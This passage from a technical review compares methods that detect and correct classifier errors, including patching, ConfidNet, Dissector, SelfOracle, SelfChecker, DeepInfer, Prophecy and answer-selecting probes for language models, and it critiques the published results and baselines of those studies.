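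For cobalt, the rules raised the recall of the network with the best F1 score from 65% to 85%, while precision fell from 82% to 80%. About 15% of the roughly 416 test days had spikes, so the rules found roughly 12 more spikes and raised about four more false alarms. F1 scores for the other three metals also rose by 1 to 7 points. But the rules' conditions came from a large pool of differently configured networks, and Lee and colleagues compare the result only with the best single networks. A plain vote among the same networks might have done as well.

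### Patching the inputs where the classifier fails

Patching trains one model to find inputs the classifier gets wrong and another to relabel them. In *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers*, Kauschke and Fürnkranz (2018) designed it for classifiers that nobody can modify or retrain, such as those built into hardware. They assume that the classifier was accurate before the data changed and that new labelled examples arrive in small batches.

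A model called the error estimator learns to predict from an input whether the old classifier will label it correctly. It trains on new labeled examples, each marked with whether the old classifier got it right. A second model, the patch, learns the true labels of the examples in the regions where the estimator predicts errors. For an unlabeled input, the estimator's prediction determines whether the old classifier or the patch classifies it.

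The estimator can divide the errors into several regions, each with its own patch. Suppose a digit classifier fails on 7s with a crossbar and on very narrow 0s. A rule-based estimator might assign these to two regions, and each patch would then have a much simpler task than recognizing all ten digits. Kauschke and Fürnkranz found that a single region generally worked just as well. They mostly used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, for both the estimator and the patches.

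The table shows their results when 1,000 new examples arrived in 100 batches. The last column gives the best of three methods that learned from the new examples without the old classifier. In the newsgroup tasks, classifiers sort messages into two broad subjects, whose subtopics differ before and after the change.

| Change in the data | Old classifier | With patching | Best method starting afresh |
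|---|---|---|---|
| New digits appear | 59.4% | 81.9% | 43.8% |
| Four digits share one label | 70.7% | 86.7% | 48.1% |
| Digits are flipped | 24.6% | 74.2% | 45.0% |
| Labels of some digits are swapped | 59.7% | 83.4% | 43.7% |
| Newsgroups, recreation or science | 67.2% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| Newsgroups, recreation or politics | 63.7% | 77.8% | 82.0% |

Patching works here, but these gains are not comparable to those from correcting ordinary misclassifications, because the researchers changed the task and the old classifier therefore made many errors of the same kind. Swapping the labels of 2s and 4s, for instance, produces errors that a patch can learn to correct from a few examples.

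The methods that started afresh were also designed for long streams of data, and some of them did badly with batches of ten. Kauschke and Fürnkranz don't report the accuracy of one random forest trained on all the new examples, which would show how much the old classifier contributed. The old classifier was no longer an advantage once there was enough labelled data. On a much longer stream of flipped digits, patching reached 91.4% and one of the methods that started afresh reached 93.6%.

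### Checking whether the corrector is just a better classifier

Any test of a separate corrector should report its accuracy on all inputs, not only on those that raise an alarm, because the corrector might do just as well without the alarm and the original classifier. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate, and adding a corrector raises accuracy to 94%. If the corrector would also be 94% accurate when labelling every input by itself, it would be simpler to use the corrector alone. The combination is useful if the corrector alone is only 85% accurate.

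The strongest comparator that Nguyen and colleagues used for bird classification was more accurate alone than when combined with the weak classifier it was correcting.

Kauschke and Lehmann (2018), in *Towards Neural Network Patching*, ran this control for a neural version of patching. Their patch and error estimator both take the activations of one hidden layer of the original network as input. Each is a small network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, somewhat larger than the internal classifiers of Kaya and colleagues. The original network stays frozen while the patch learns from the changed data.

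They trained convolutional networks on some of a dataset's classes and then introduced the rest. The table shows the accuracy when a patch labels every input and when the same kind of patch is used only if the estimator predicts an error. The accuracies are averages over the period after the new classes appear, including the time when the patch is still learning.

| Classes the original network knew | Original network | Patch on every input | Patch only after an alarm |
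|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 digits | 50.8% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| 7 of 10 digits | 70.2% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 9 of 10 digits | 88.8% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| 18 of 36 letters and digits | 48.9% | 89.1% | 87.7% |
| 26 of 36 letters and digits | 69.9% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| 34 of 36 letters and digits | 90.3% | 91.8% | 93.1% |

In the first row, adding an alarm and a patch raised accuracy by 41 points, but using the patch without the alarm raised it more. Kauschke and Lehmann found that the patch generally did better without the alarm when the original network was right on no more than about 65% of the changed data.

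The alarm did help with more accurate networks. With nine known digits, the patch alone raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and using the patch only after an alarm added another 2.1. Part of this advantage is temporary, because the original network is most useful while the patch has seen little data. By the end of the test with 34 known letters and digits, the difference was only 0.06 points.

These errors were also unusually easy to find. A network trained on the digits 0 to 8 can never label a 9 correctly, so an estimator could detect most of its errors just by recognizing 9s. Ordinary misclassifications are spread over many classes and often resemble correct predictions.

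Estimating errors was hard even in this setting. The estimator chooses between only two answers, while the patch for letters and digits chooses among 36, yet by the end of the tests the estimator was no more accurate than the patch. Kauschke and Lehmann conclude that recognizing where a network fails is significantly harder than telling two letters apart.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

A trained corrector has less to learn from when the classifier makes few mistakes, as does SelfChecker's layer search. The classifier may make especially few mistakes on its own training data, because it has already learned to label those examples correctly. ConfidNet, one of the trained detectors compared with SelfChecker, also has too few mistakes to learn from in this case.

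Kauschke and Lehmann tested whether a patch should learn only from the original network's errors, which gives it a smaller problem to solve. When they assumed a perfect choice between the patch and the original network, this patch did better than one trained on everything. On letters and digits, with new digits appearing, the average accuracy was 95.7% with the patch trained only on errors and 92.4% with the other. But choosing perfectly requires the true label, as does choosing the best layer in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues.

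With a learned estimator, the order reversed. For a convolutional network trained on 26 of the 36 classes, a patch trained only on errors gave 90.4%, compared with 91.6% for a patch trained on everything. The estimator sometimes sends the patch inputs that the original network would have labelled correctly, and a patch trained only on errors has not learned to label them.

The shortage of examples also slowed learning. When the original network could recognize nine of the ten digits, the patch trained only on errors needed an average of 5.7 batches to recover from the change, compared with 1.2 for the patch trained on all examples.

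A compromise is to train the patch on the real errors plus the correct predictions that the estimator wrongly flags. The patch can then learn to return the original label after a false alarm, as a classifier sometimes does after seeing a repaired image. With nine known digits, this method averaged 96.8% accuracy, slightly above the 96.7% for training on everything, and recovered after an average of 1.0 batches.

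### Restoring an emotion missing from the training data

Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, trained a model to correct a neural network's predictions using hidden features from several parts of the network. The dataset contains 15,339 photographs of faces labelled with seven emotions. They trained the network on six emotions, ran it on new photographs that included the seventh, and saved the outputs of its convolutional, recurrent, attention and final hidden layers. They then trained the corrector on these outputs with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each reduces the remaining error. They repeated this with each emotion left out in turn.

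The second column below shows how often the corrected system recognized the missing emotion. The third shows how often a network trained on all seven emotions recognized it without a corrector. The last column shows how many more faces from other classes received the missing emotion's label after correction.

| Missing emotion | With corrector | Network trained on all seven | Increase in wrong uses of the label |
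|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 77% | 90% | 9.5 points |
| Neutral | 59% | 90% | 7.2 points |
| Surprise | 51% | 78% | 1.5 points |
| Disgust | 48% | 74% | 2.9 points |
| Fear | 24% | 43% | 0.1 points |
| Sadness | 24% | 78% | 2.3 points |
| Anger | 20% | 67% | 0.2 points |

The saved features contain information about emotions that the network never learned to label. The corrector for anger recognized about 44 of the 216 angry test faces and wrongly labelled only about seven of the other 3,619 faces as angry. The corrector for happiness recognized far more of the happy faces but made more errors on other faces, replacing 12.4% of the network's correct sadness labels and 9.7% of its correct anger labels with wrong ones.

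The study is weak evidence for error correction, though. Before correction, the network misclassified every face showing the missing emotion because it could not recognize that emotion. A large improvement on these faces doesn't show that the corrector can find ordinary mistakes among the classes the network was trained on.

The corrector also learned from labelled examples of the missing emotion, which were not in the network's training data. Training the network on all seven emotions worked better in every case, and Lebedev and colleagues acknowledge that correction is generally less effective than full retraining. However, training the corrector takes much less computation.

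Lebedev and colleagues describe the corrector both as a detector for unfamiliar faces and as a classifier trained on the true emotion labels. If it can output all seven emotion labels, it could classify every test image by itself. They don't report its accuracy when used alone, so we can't tell whether combining it with the network helps.

The results also contain small inconsistencies. By the paper's definitions, the share of errors corrected for a missing emotion should equal the final accuracy for that emotion, since the network got all of these faces wrong. For happiness, however, the two published figures are 81.1% and 77%. Small differences between emotions are therefore hard to trust, though the overall findings don't change.

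### Choosing among a language model's answers

A language model generates its answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so a corrector first needs a set of candidate answers. It can get them by running the model on the same question several times with some randomness. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden-layer activations, can then estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The corrector outputs the answer with the highest estimate.

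This suits questions with a definite correct answer, because training the probe requires examples of right and wrong answers. For each training question, its designers let the model answer, compare the answer with the known one, and save the activations h at a chosen layer and position in the text. A simple probe calculates

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the number b.

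Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, saying "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. The most common answer is wrong. If the probe gives "Sydney" a 35% probability of being correct and "Canberra" 80%, the corrector chooses "Canberra".

Unlike the classifier of Veikherman and colleagues, a probe can check each candidate even when the right one isn't known in advance. But it can't choose an answer the model never produces. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts include a right answer 40% of the time and a hundred include one 99% of the time. More attempts can also produce more wrong answers, and the probe might give any of them a high score.

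A probe that detects errors well may still be useless for choosing answers. It could learn to recognize easy questions, giving high scores to every answer about famous capitals and low scores to every answer about obscure villages. Its scores would then separate right answers from wrong ones across the whole test, but wouldn't distinguish "Canberra" from "Sydney" when the question is the capital of Australia. Testing how well it chooses among answers to the same question avoids this problem.

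The probe may also learn cues that exist only in its training task. For example, a probe trained on questions about capital cities might detect signs that a place name is familiar, which are irrelevant to arithmetic. Researchers can test whether the probe has learned something more general by applying it to a different task without retraining and measuring the accuracy of the answers it selects.

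The control for this kind of corrector is to let the probe choose the answer to every question and compare its accuracy with that of the most common answer in the same samples. Comparing it only with the model's first answer would credit the probe with any improvement from asking the question several times.

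## Comparison with detectors that only flag inputs

Most published error detectors only flag inputs that the classifier may have mislabeled. A detector that also suggests labels still has to flag errors about as well as they do, because replacing the classifier's labels lowers accuracy when too many alarms are false. Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker against ConfidNet, Dissector and SelfOracle, and later studies added DeepInfer and Prophecy. None of these five suggests a label, although Dissector already computes nearly everything it would need to suggest one.

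### Estimating the score of the true class

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposes judging a prediction by the softmax score of the true class instead of the top score. For the misread 6, this would lower the score from 84% to 11%.

If the true class scores above 50%, the prediction must be right, since no other class can score higher. With K classes, the top score is at least 1/K, so the prediction must be wrong if the true class scores below 1/K. Between these limits, the prediction could be right or wrong. The misread 6 is in this range because its true class scores just above 1/K, which is 10% for ten digits. In practice, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the true-class scores of right and wrong predictions on CIFAR-10.

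Nobody knows the true class when the classifier is in use, so their detector, ConfidNet, learns to estimate its score. ConfidNet is a small network of five layers that takes the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

(c − softmax score of the true class)²

over the training data. In a second stage, ConfidNet also adjusts its own copy of the classifier's earlier layers, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, describes the alarm as a simple threshold on this number.

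The number c isn't attached to any class. If c is 0.11 for the misread 6, we could look for the class with the closest softmax score and find "6". But if c were estimated as 0.03, it would be closer to the eight other digits' scores of 0.006 than to the 0.11 of "6". Such a small error would make the method useless for suggesting labels.

Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet ranked errors better than the top softmax score and the trust score in every setting they tested, with the largest improvements on small networks and simple datasets. Its weakness is that the classifier already labels nearly all of the training images correctly, so few of ConfidNet's training examples have a low true-class score.

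### Checking the prediction at several layers

Dissector attaches sub-models to the hidden layers, much like the internal classifiers of Kaya and colleagues. According to Xiao and colleagues, each sub-model scores every class, and Dissector uses these scores to judge whether the input supports the final prediction. It combines the results with weights that can grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially. Someone has to build the sub-models by hand for each network, and Dissector's designers don't specify a threshold for flagging an input.

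Dissector's class scores could also supply a suggested label. For the misread 6, suppose three sub-models give "1" scores of 45%, 20% and 30%, and give "6" scores of 40%, 70% and 60%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the weighted averages are 29% for "1" and 60% for "6", so Dissector could suggest "6" with almost no extra computation. These suggestions might not be accurate, since early exits recovered few of the right labels that hidden layers contain. But Dissector would be a useful baseline for SelfChecker's suggestions because both use the same layers.

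### Measuring how well an image can be rebuilt

SelfOracle monitors the camera images that a self-driving car receives and calls for human help when they look unfamiliar. The version in the comparison uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. An autoencoder trained on clear roads should have a low error on an image of another clear road and a high error on an image of a snowstorm.

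SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, which is a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to the errors on normal data. It sets the threshold so that 5% of the distribution lies above it, and is therefore designed to flag about 5% of normal images.

SelfOracle's autoencoder never uses the classifier's hidden layers or the classes, so its reconstruction error doesn't indicate any alternative label. Classifying the reconstructed image could produce a suggested label, as in the repair methods, but SelfOracle doesn't do this.

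### The head-to-head results

The table gives averages over the ten combinations of network and image dataset in the 2021 SelfChecker paper. The false positive rates of the three other detectors are averages of the published individual rates, and the times for ConfidNet and SelfOracle are averages over the three networks.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 score | Time per image |
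|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% | 34.98 ms |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.00% | 59.30% | 1.1 ms |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.72% | 57.83% | 50.47 ms |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.31% | 10.25% | 1.4 ms |

SelfChecker had the highest F1 score on all ten combinations. On MNIST with ConvNet, though, it raised only one more justified alarm and one fewer false alarm than Dissector. ConfidNet was about 30 times faster than SelfChecker, so it could be the better choice for a system that has to react quickly, despite its lower score. Dissector's time includes running the sub-models, which its designers left out of their own measurements.

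Dissector caught more errors than SelfChecker for all three networks on FMNIST and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged about four to eight times as many correct predictions. A stricter threshold would reduce both figures, so the comparison doesn't show which detector catches more errors at the same number of false alarms.

Much of SelfChecker's lead on FMNIST comes from boosting, the step that withdraws an alarm when the original prediction is also the best candidate label.

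| Network and dataset | Dissector | ConfidNet | SelfChecker without boosting | SelfChecker with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, FMNIST | 45.98% | 54.86% | 49.88% | 58.66% |
| ResNet-20, FMNIST | 54.14% | 58.74% | 55.41% | 63.03% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 66.96% | 63.67% | 78.52% | 82.14% |

On FMNIST, ConfidNet had a higher F1 score than SelfChecker's layer vote alone. Scoring the candidate labels put SelfChecker ahead, even though its suggested labels there were right after only 26% to 29% of justified alarms. Searching for a better label can therefore improve the alarm without producing a good suggestion. On CIFAR-100, the layer vote was well ahead even without boosting. Similar scoring might also help Dissector, but nobody seems to have tried it.

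Flagging every prediction would give an average F1 score of about 20% on these ten combinations, twice what SelfOracle achieved. SelfOracle scored so low partly because Xiao and colleagues kept its fixed 5% threshold, while choosing thresholds for ConfidNet and Dissector that maximized F1 on the validation data. But a better threshold wouldn't solve the main problem. On CIFAR-10, SelfOracle flagged 5–7% of errors and 4% of correct predictions, so most misclassified photographs looked as familiar as the correctly classified ones.

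SelfOracle came much closer to SelfChecker on the driving videos it was built for, with F1 scores of 46.43% for DAVE-2 and 32.25% for Chauffeur, compared with SelfChecker's 49.88% and 37.25%. For DAVE-2, SelfChecker detected 201 of the 203 anomalies and SelfOracle detected 156, but SelfChecker also raised more false alarms. Both took longer than on single images because they analyse 32 frames before raising an alarm.

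In 2022, Xiao and colleagues added two more combinations, which left the average F1 scores nearly unchanged at 67.92% for SelfChecker, 58.77% for ConfidNet, 58.22% for Dissector and 12.45% for SelfOracle. On one of the additions, the ConvNet that misclassifies more than half of CIFAR-100, SelfChecker had a higher F1 score than Dissector (80.12% against 77.94%). However, 83% of Dissector's alarms were justified, compared with 71% of SelfChecker's, so a person reviewing the alarms might well prefer Dissector.

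Xiao and colleagues also compared Dissector and SelfChecker on mixtures of ordinary and attacked images. SelfChecker's average F1 score was 80.07%, and Dissector's was 45.53%. Dissector's true positive rate ranged from 1% to 77%, depending on the dataset and attack. They attribute this to the threshold, which they had chosen on validation data. A detector can rank attacked images as more suspicious than ordinary ones and still miss most of them if its threshold is poorly set.

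### The missing softmax baseline

These experiments omit the top softmax score, so they don't show how well it would have done with a tuned threshold. It could have been a strong baseline, since none of the 18 published detectors in Shin and Kim's comparison beat it on ViT-B/16. However, that comparison didn't use ordinary test images, so it doesn't show how SelfChecker would have performed.

ConfidNet's results are also hard to compare across the two papers, even when both treat errors as positive. AUPR-Error, the main measure that Corbière and colleagues use, does so, but it is roughly the share of alarms that are justified, averaged over all possible true positive rates, whereas an F1 score measures performance at one threshold.

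The same detector can look good on one measure and poor on another. For a small MNIST network, Corbière and colleagues report that the top softmax score has an AUROC of 97.13% but an AUPR-Error of only 37.70%. The network makes so few errors that even a good ranking places many correct predictions among the most doubtful ones.

### Working backwards to conditions on the input

DeepInfer looks for signs of error in the input features. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan designed it for networks that classify rows of numbers, such as a patient's blood glucose and age (*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, 2024).

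The method starts with a condition on the output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and calculates what the last layer's input must be to meet it. For example, if a layer computes 2x + 1 and its output must be at least 5, then x must be at least 2. This becomes the condition on the previous layer's output, and the process repeats back to the input features.

Real layers have many inputs and outputs, and an exact inverse often doesn't exist. DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation, γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the layer's matrix of weights. As printed, the rule for a linear layer turns "output ≥ n" into

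x ≥ γn − b,

where b is the layer's bias. This isn't a reliable inverse. If a layer computes −2x + 1 and must output at least 0.95, x must be at most 0.025. The printed rule instead requires x to be at least −1.475. An input of 0.5 would satisfy the rule but give an output of 0. The resulting conditions are therefore better understood as rough warning signs than as guarantees.

DeepInfer then counts how often the validation data violate the condition for each feature, and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it compares the number of features above the threshold with the number below it, and marks the prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. A violated condition identifies an unusual measurement, such as a very high glucose value, but does not identify an alternative class. The missing label hardly matters in these experiments, because all four datasets have only two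 classes, which leaves only one alternative.

Ahmed and colleagues report an average F1 score of 84% for DeepInfer on the more accurate networks, compared with 52% for SelfChecker. But they count correct predictions as positive, so a detector that raises few alarms can still score well. For one diabetes network with 119 correct predictions and 34 errors, DeepInfer's F1 score was 87.4%, although it caught only one error. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 87.5%. Another table in the paper lists 43 "incorrect" and two "uncertain" verdicts for this network, so it isn't clear how many alarms DeepInfer raised.

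They also report a correlation of 0.88 between violated conditions and wrong predictions. This seems to compare totals across the 29 networks, whose test sets range from 153 to 2,116 examples. A larger test set naturally has more of both, so the correlation doesn't show that the violations occur on the wrong predictions.

The comparison put SelfChecker at a disadvantage. Ahmed and colleagues found that it doesn't work properly on networks with a single output, and it crashed on five of the 29 networks. DeepInfer was 3.27 times faster, but the difference means little because SelfChecker was running on networks it can't handle.

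### Finding rules in the neurons

Prophecy extracts rules of the form "if these neurons have these values, the output has this property". Pinconschi and colleagues were the first to use it for judging individual predictions. They recorded the neuron values for correctly and incorrectly classified examples, then trained a decision tree on each layer to separate the two groups. For example, a rule from one tree might be that a prediction is probably wrong if neuron 12 is above 0.7 and neuron 40 is below 0.1.

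For a new input, each layer's tree votes "correct" or "incorrect", and the majority decides. A tie is "uncertain" and counts as an alarm. The trees are trained only on whether the prediction is right, so all errors get the same label, regardless of their true class. The rules can in principle describe other properties, including a particular output label. Trees trained on the true labels could suggest a corrected label, but they would then be another form of internal classifier.

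### Repeating the experiments

Pinconschi and colleagues tried to repeat the published results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer, then compared both with Prophecy. They reproduced SelfChecker's alarm rates on the only network available. They also reproduced DeepInfer's results for the diabetes and house-price data, but not for the bank and credit data. For one bank network, they found 1,707 correct predictions out of 2,116, while the original paper lists 1,054. The larger count is consistent with the network's published accuracy of about 80%.

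An attempt to reproduce DeepInfer's main comparison with SelfChecker was abandoned. The counts of correct and incorrect predictions seemed to be reversed between two tables, the names of two networks were swapped, and some scripts read results from files that the package had no instructions for creating.

To avoid arguments about which outcome is positive, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

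MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

The score is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Swapping positive and negative leaves it unchanged. The table shows the published values and the resources needed to set up each detector for ConvNet on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Average MCC, 29 small networks | MCC, ConvNet on CIFAR-10 | Set-up time | Peak memory |
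|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.63 | 56 seconds | 31 GB |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 | 32 minutes | 43 GB |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 | 2 minutes | 4 GB |

Only Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without modification. To use DeepInfer on images, Pinconschi and colleagues had to start it from an inner layer instead of the pixels and skip the layers it couldn't process.

Prophecy failed on CIFAR-10, catching 5% of errors, because ConvNet made few errors on its training data. ConfidNet has the same problem. When Prophecy was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it caught 74% of errors and its MCC rose to 0.50, but it also flagged 18% of correct predictions, so nearly half of its alarms were false.

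DeepInfer's apparent lead on the small networks is doubtful. The number of errors should equal TP + FN, the flagged errors plus the missed ones, but in all 30 rows of DeepInfer's results it equals FP + FN. The most likely explanation is that "true" and "false" refer to whether the classifier was right, not whether the detector was. On CIFAR-10, DeepInfer would then have caught 76% of errors but flagged 49% of correct predictions, with an MCC of 0.22 instead of 0.63.

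A smaller problem is that Prophecy's counts imply 1,860 errors in one CIFAR-10 run and 2,043 in the other, although ConvNet makes 1,955 on the test set. SelfChecker's counts match that total, so its CIFAR-10 result is the most reliable in the comparison, and the ranking on the small networks should carry little weight.

Neither Pinconschi and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues tested SelfChecker's suggested labels, so the independent evidence covers only its alarms.

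### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data, regardless of whether the prediction is right. One common approach measures distance in a hidden layer. For each class c, it calculates the average activation vector μ_c of the training examples, and it uses a covariance matrix Σ to record how much the neurons normally vary. The distance from a new vector h to class c is

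d_c = √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)].

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. If the neurons vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that neuron's standard deviation. Suppose h differs from the average for class 6 by 3 at one neuron with a standard deviation of 1, and by 10 at another with a standard deviation of 10. The distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. The difference of 10 contributes little because that neuron often varies that much. If even the closest class is too far away, the detector flags the input.

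Xiao and colleagues mention another approach, which uses the output scores and combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input. Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs by a number T before softmax. The input changes raise the top score and are meant to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The detector flags the input if the top score stays low.

Temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher top score, although it never changes the order of the classes for a single input. Suppose three classes have raw outputs of 4, 0 and 0 for one image, and 3, 0 and −20 for another. The top scores are 96.5% and 95.3%. With T = 2, they become 78.7% and 81.8%, so the first image is now more doubtful than the second. Temperature scaling could therefore make an error detector better or worse, whereas Xiao et al. and Corbière et al. both argue that it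 can't help to find errors because it doesn't change the ranking of the scores. It would have been a fair method to include in the comparison.

### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) gives an example of an unfamiliar input with a clear label. MNIST digits have a completely black background, and adding slight noise to that background can make an automatic check reject a digit that people still read easily. If the classifier also labels the digit correctly, an error detector should not flag it.

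The opposite case, in which an input looks ordinary but gets the wrong label, is at least as important. A digit that could be a 1 or a 4 may be one such input. SelfOracle failed to flag about 93–95% of the misclassified photographs in CIFAR-10, which suggests that such errors are common.

The table also includes an input outside all the classes, a handwritten "B", for which every suggested digit would be wrong.

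| Input to a digit classifier | Prediction | Familiar? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 6 | "6" | Yes | Keep the label |
| 6 on a noisy background | "6" | No | Keep the label |
| Ordinary-looking 6 | "1" | Yes | Raise an alarm and suggest "6" |
| 6 on a noisy background | "1" | No | Raise an alarm and suggest "6" |
| Letter "B" | "8" | No | Raise an alarm without a suggestion |

An out-of-distribution detector treats the second, fourth and fifth inputs alike, although each needs a different response. An error detector that suggests labels should separate the second from the fourth, but it may suggest a meaningless label with high confidence for the fifth.

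### Screening first and checking second

Xiao and colleagues sensibly propose screening out unfamiliar inputs, much as InputReflector does, before running SelfChecker. But they don't test the combination, and the screen makes mistakes of its own.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs belong to none of the classes, and the classifier labels 8,100 of the other 9,000 correctly. The screen rejects 80% of the 1,000 and 5% of the 9,000. It therefore rejects 800 inputs that belong to no class, 405 that the classifier labeled correctly, and 45 that it labeled incorrectly. If rejected inputs get no label, the 405 correct labels are lost.

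The screen doesn't increase the net gain from replacing labels either. With a true positive rate of 60%, a false positive rate of 2% and a hit rate of 50%, SelfChecker would add about 108 correct labels without the screen and 103 with it. Inputs that belong to none of the classes don't affect this number, since replacing one wrong label with another doesn't add a correct one. With the screen, up to 800 fewer inputs receive a meaningless label, which could matter a great deal in a hospital, where someone might act on the label.

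The benefit depends on how many inputs belong to no class. If only ten of the 10,000 do, the same screen catches eight of them and rejects about 500 others, so more than 98% of its rejections are mistakes.

Reversing the order would largely avoid this problem. The error detector could flag inputs first, and the screen could then control only whether a suggested label is shown. In the first example, the error detector flags 702 inputs that have a valid class. If the screen rejects 5% of these, about 35 lose their suggestion, but the screen causes no correct prediction to be lost. The number of lost suggestions would probably be higher, since flagged inputs tend to be less typical. However, an input outside the classes would keep its wrong label if the error detector did not flag it.

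SelfChecker may not need a separate program to screen inputs. It could withhold its suggested label when its density estimates are very low for every class, much as low density already serves as a warning sign for the driving networks.
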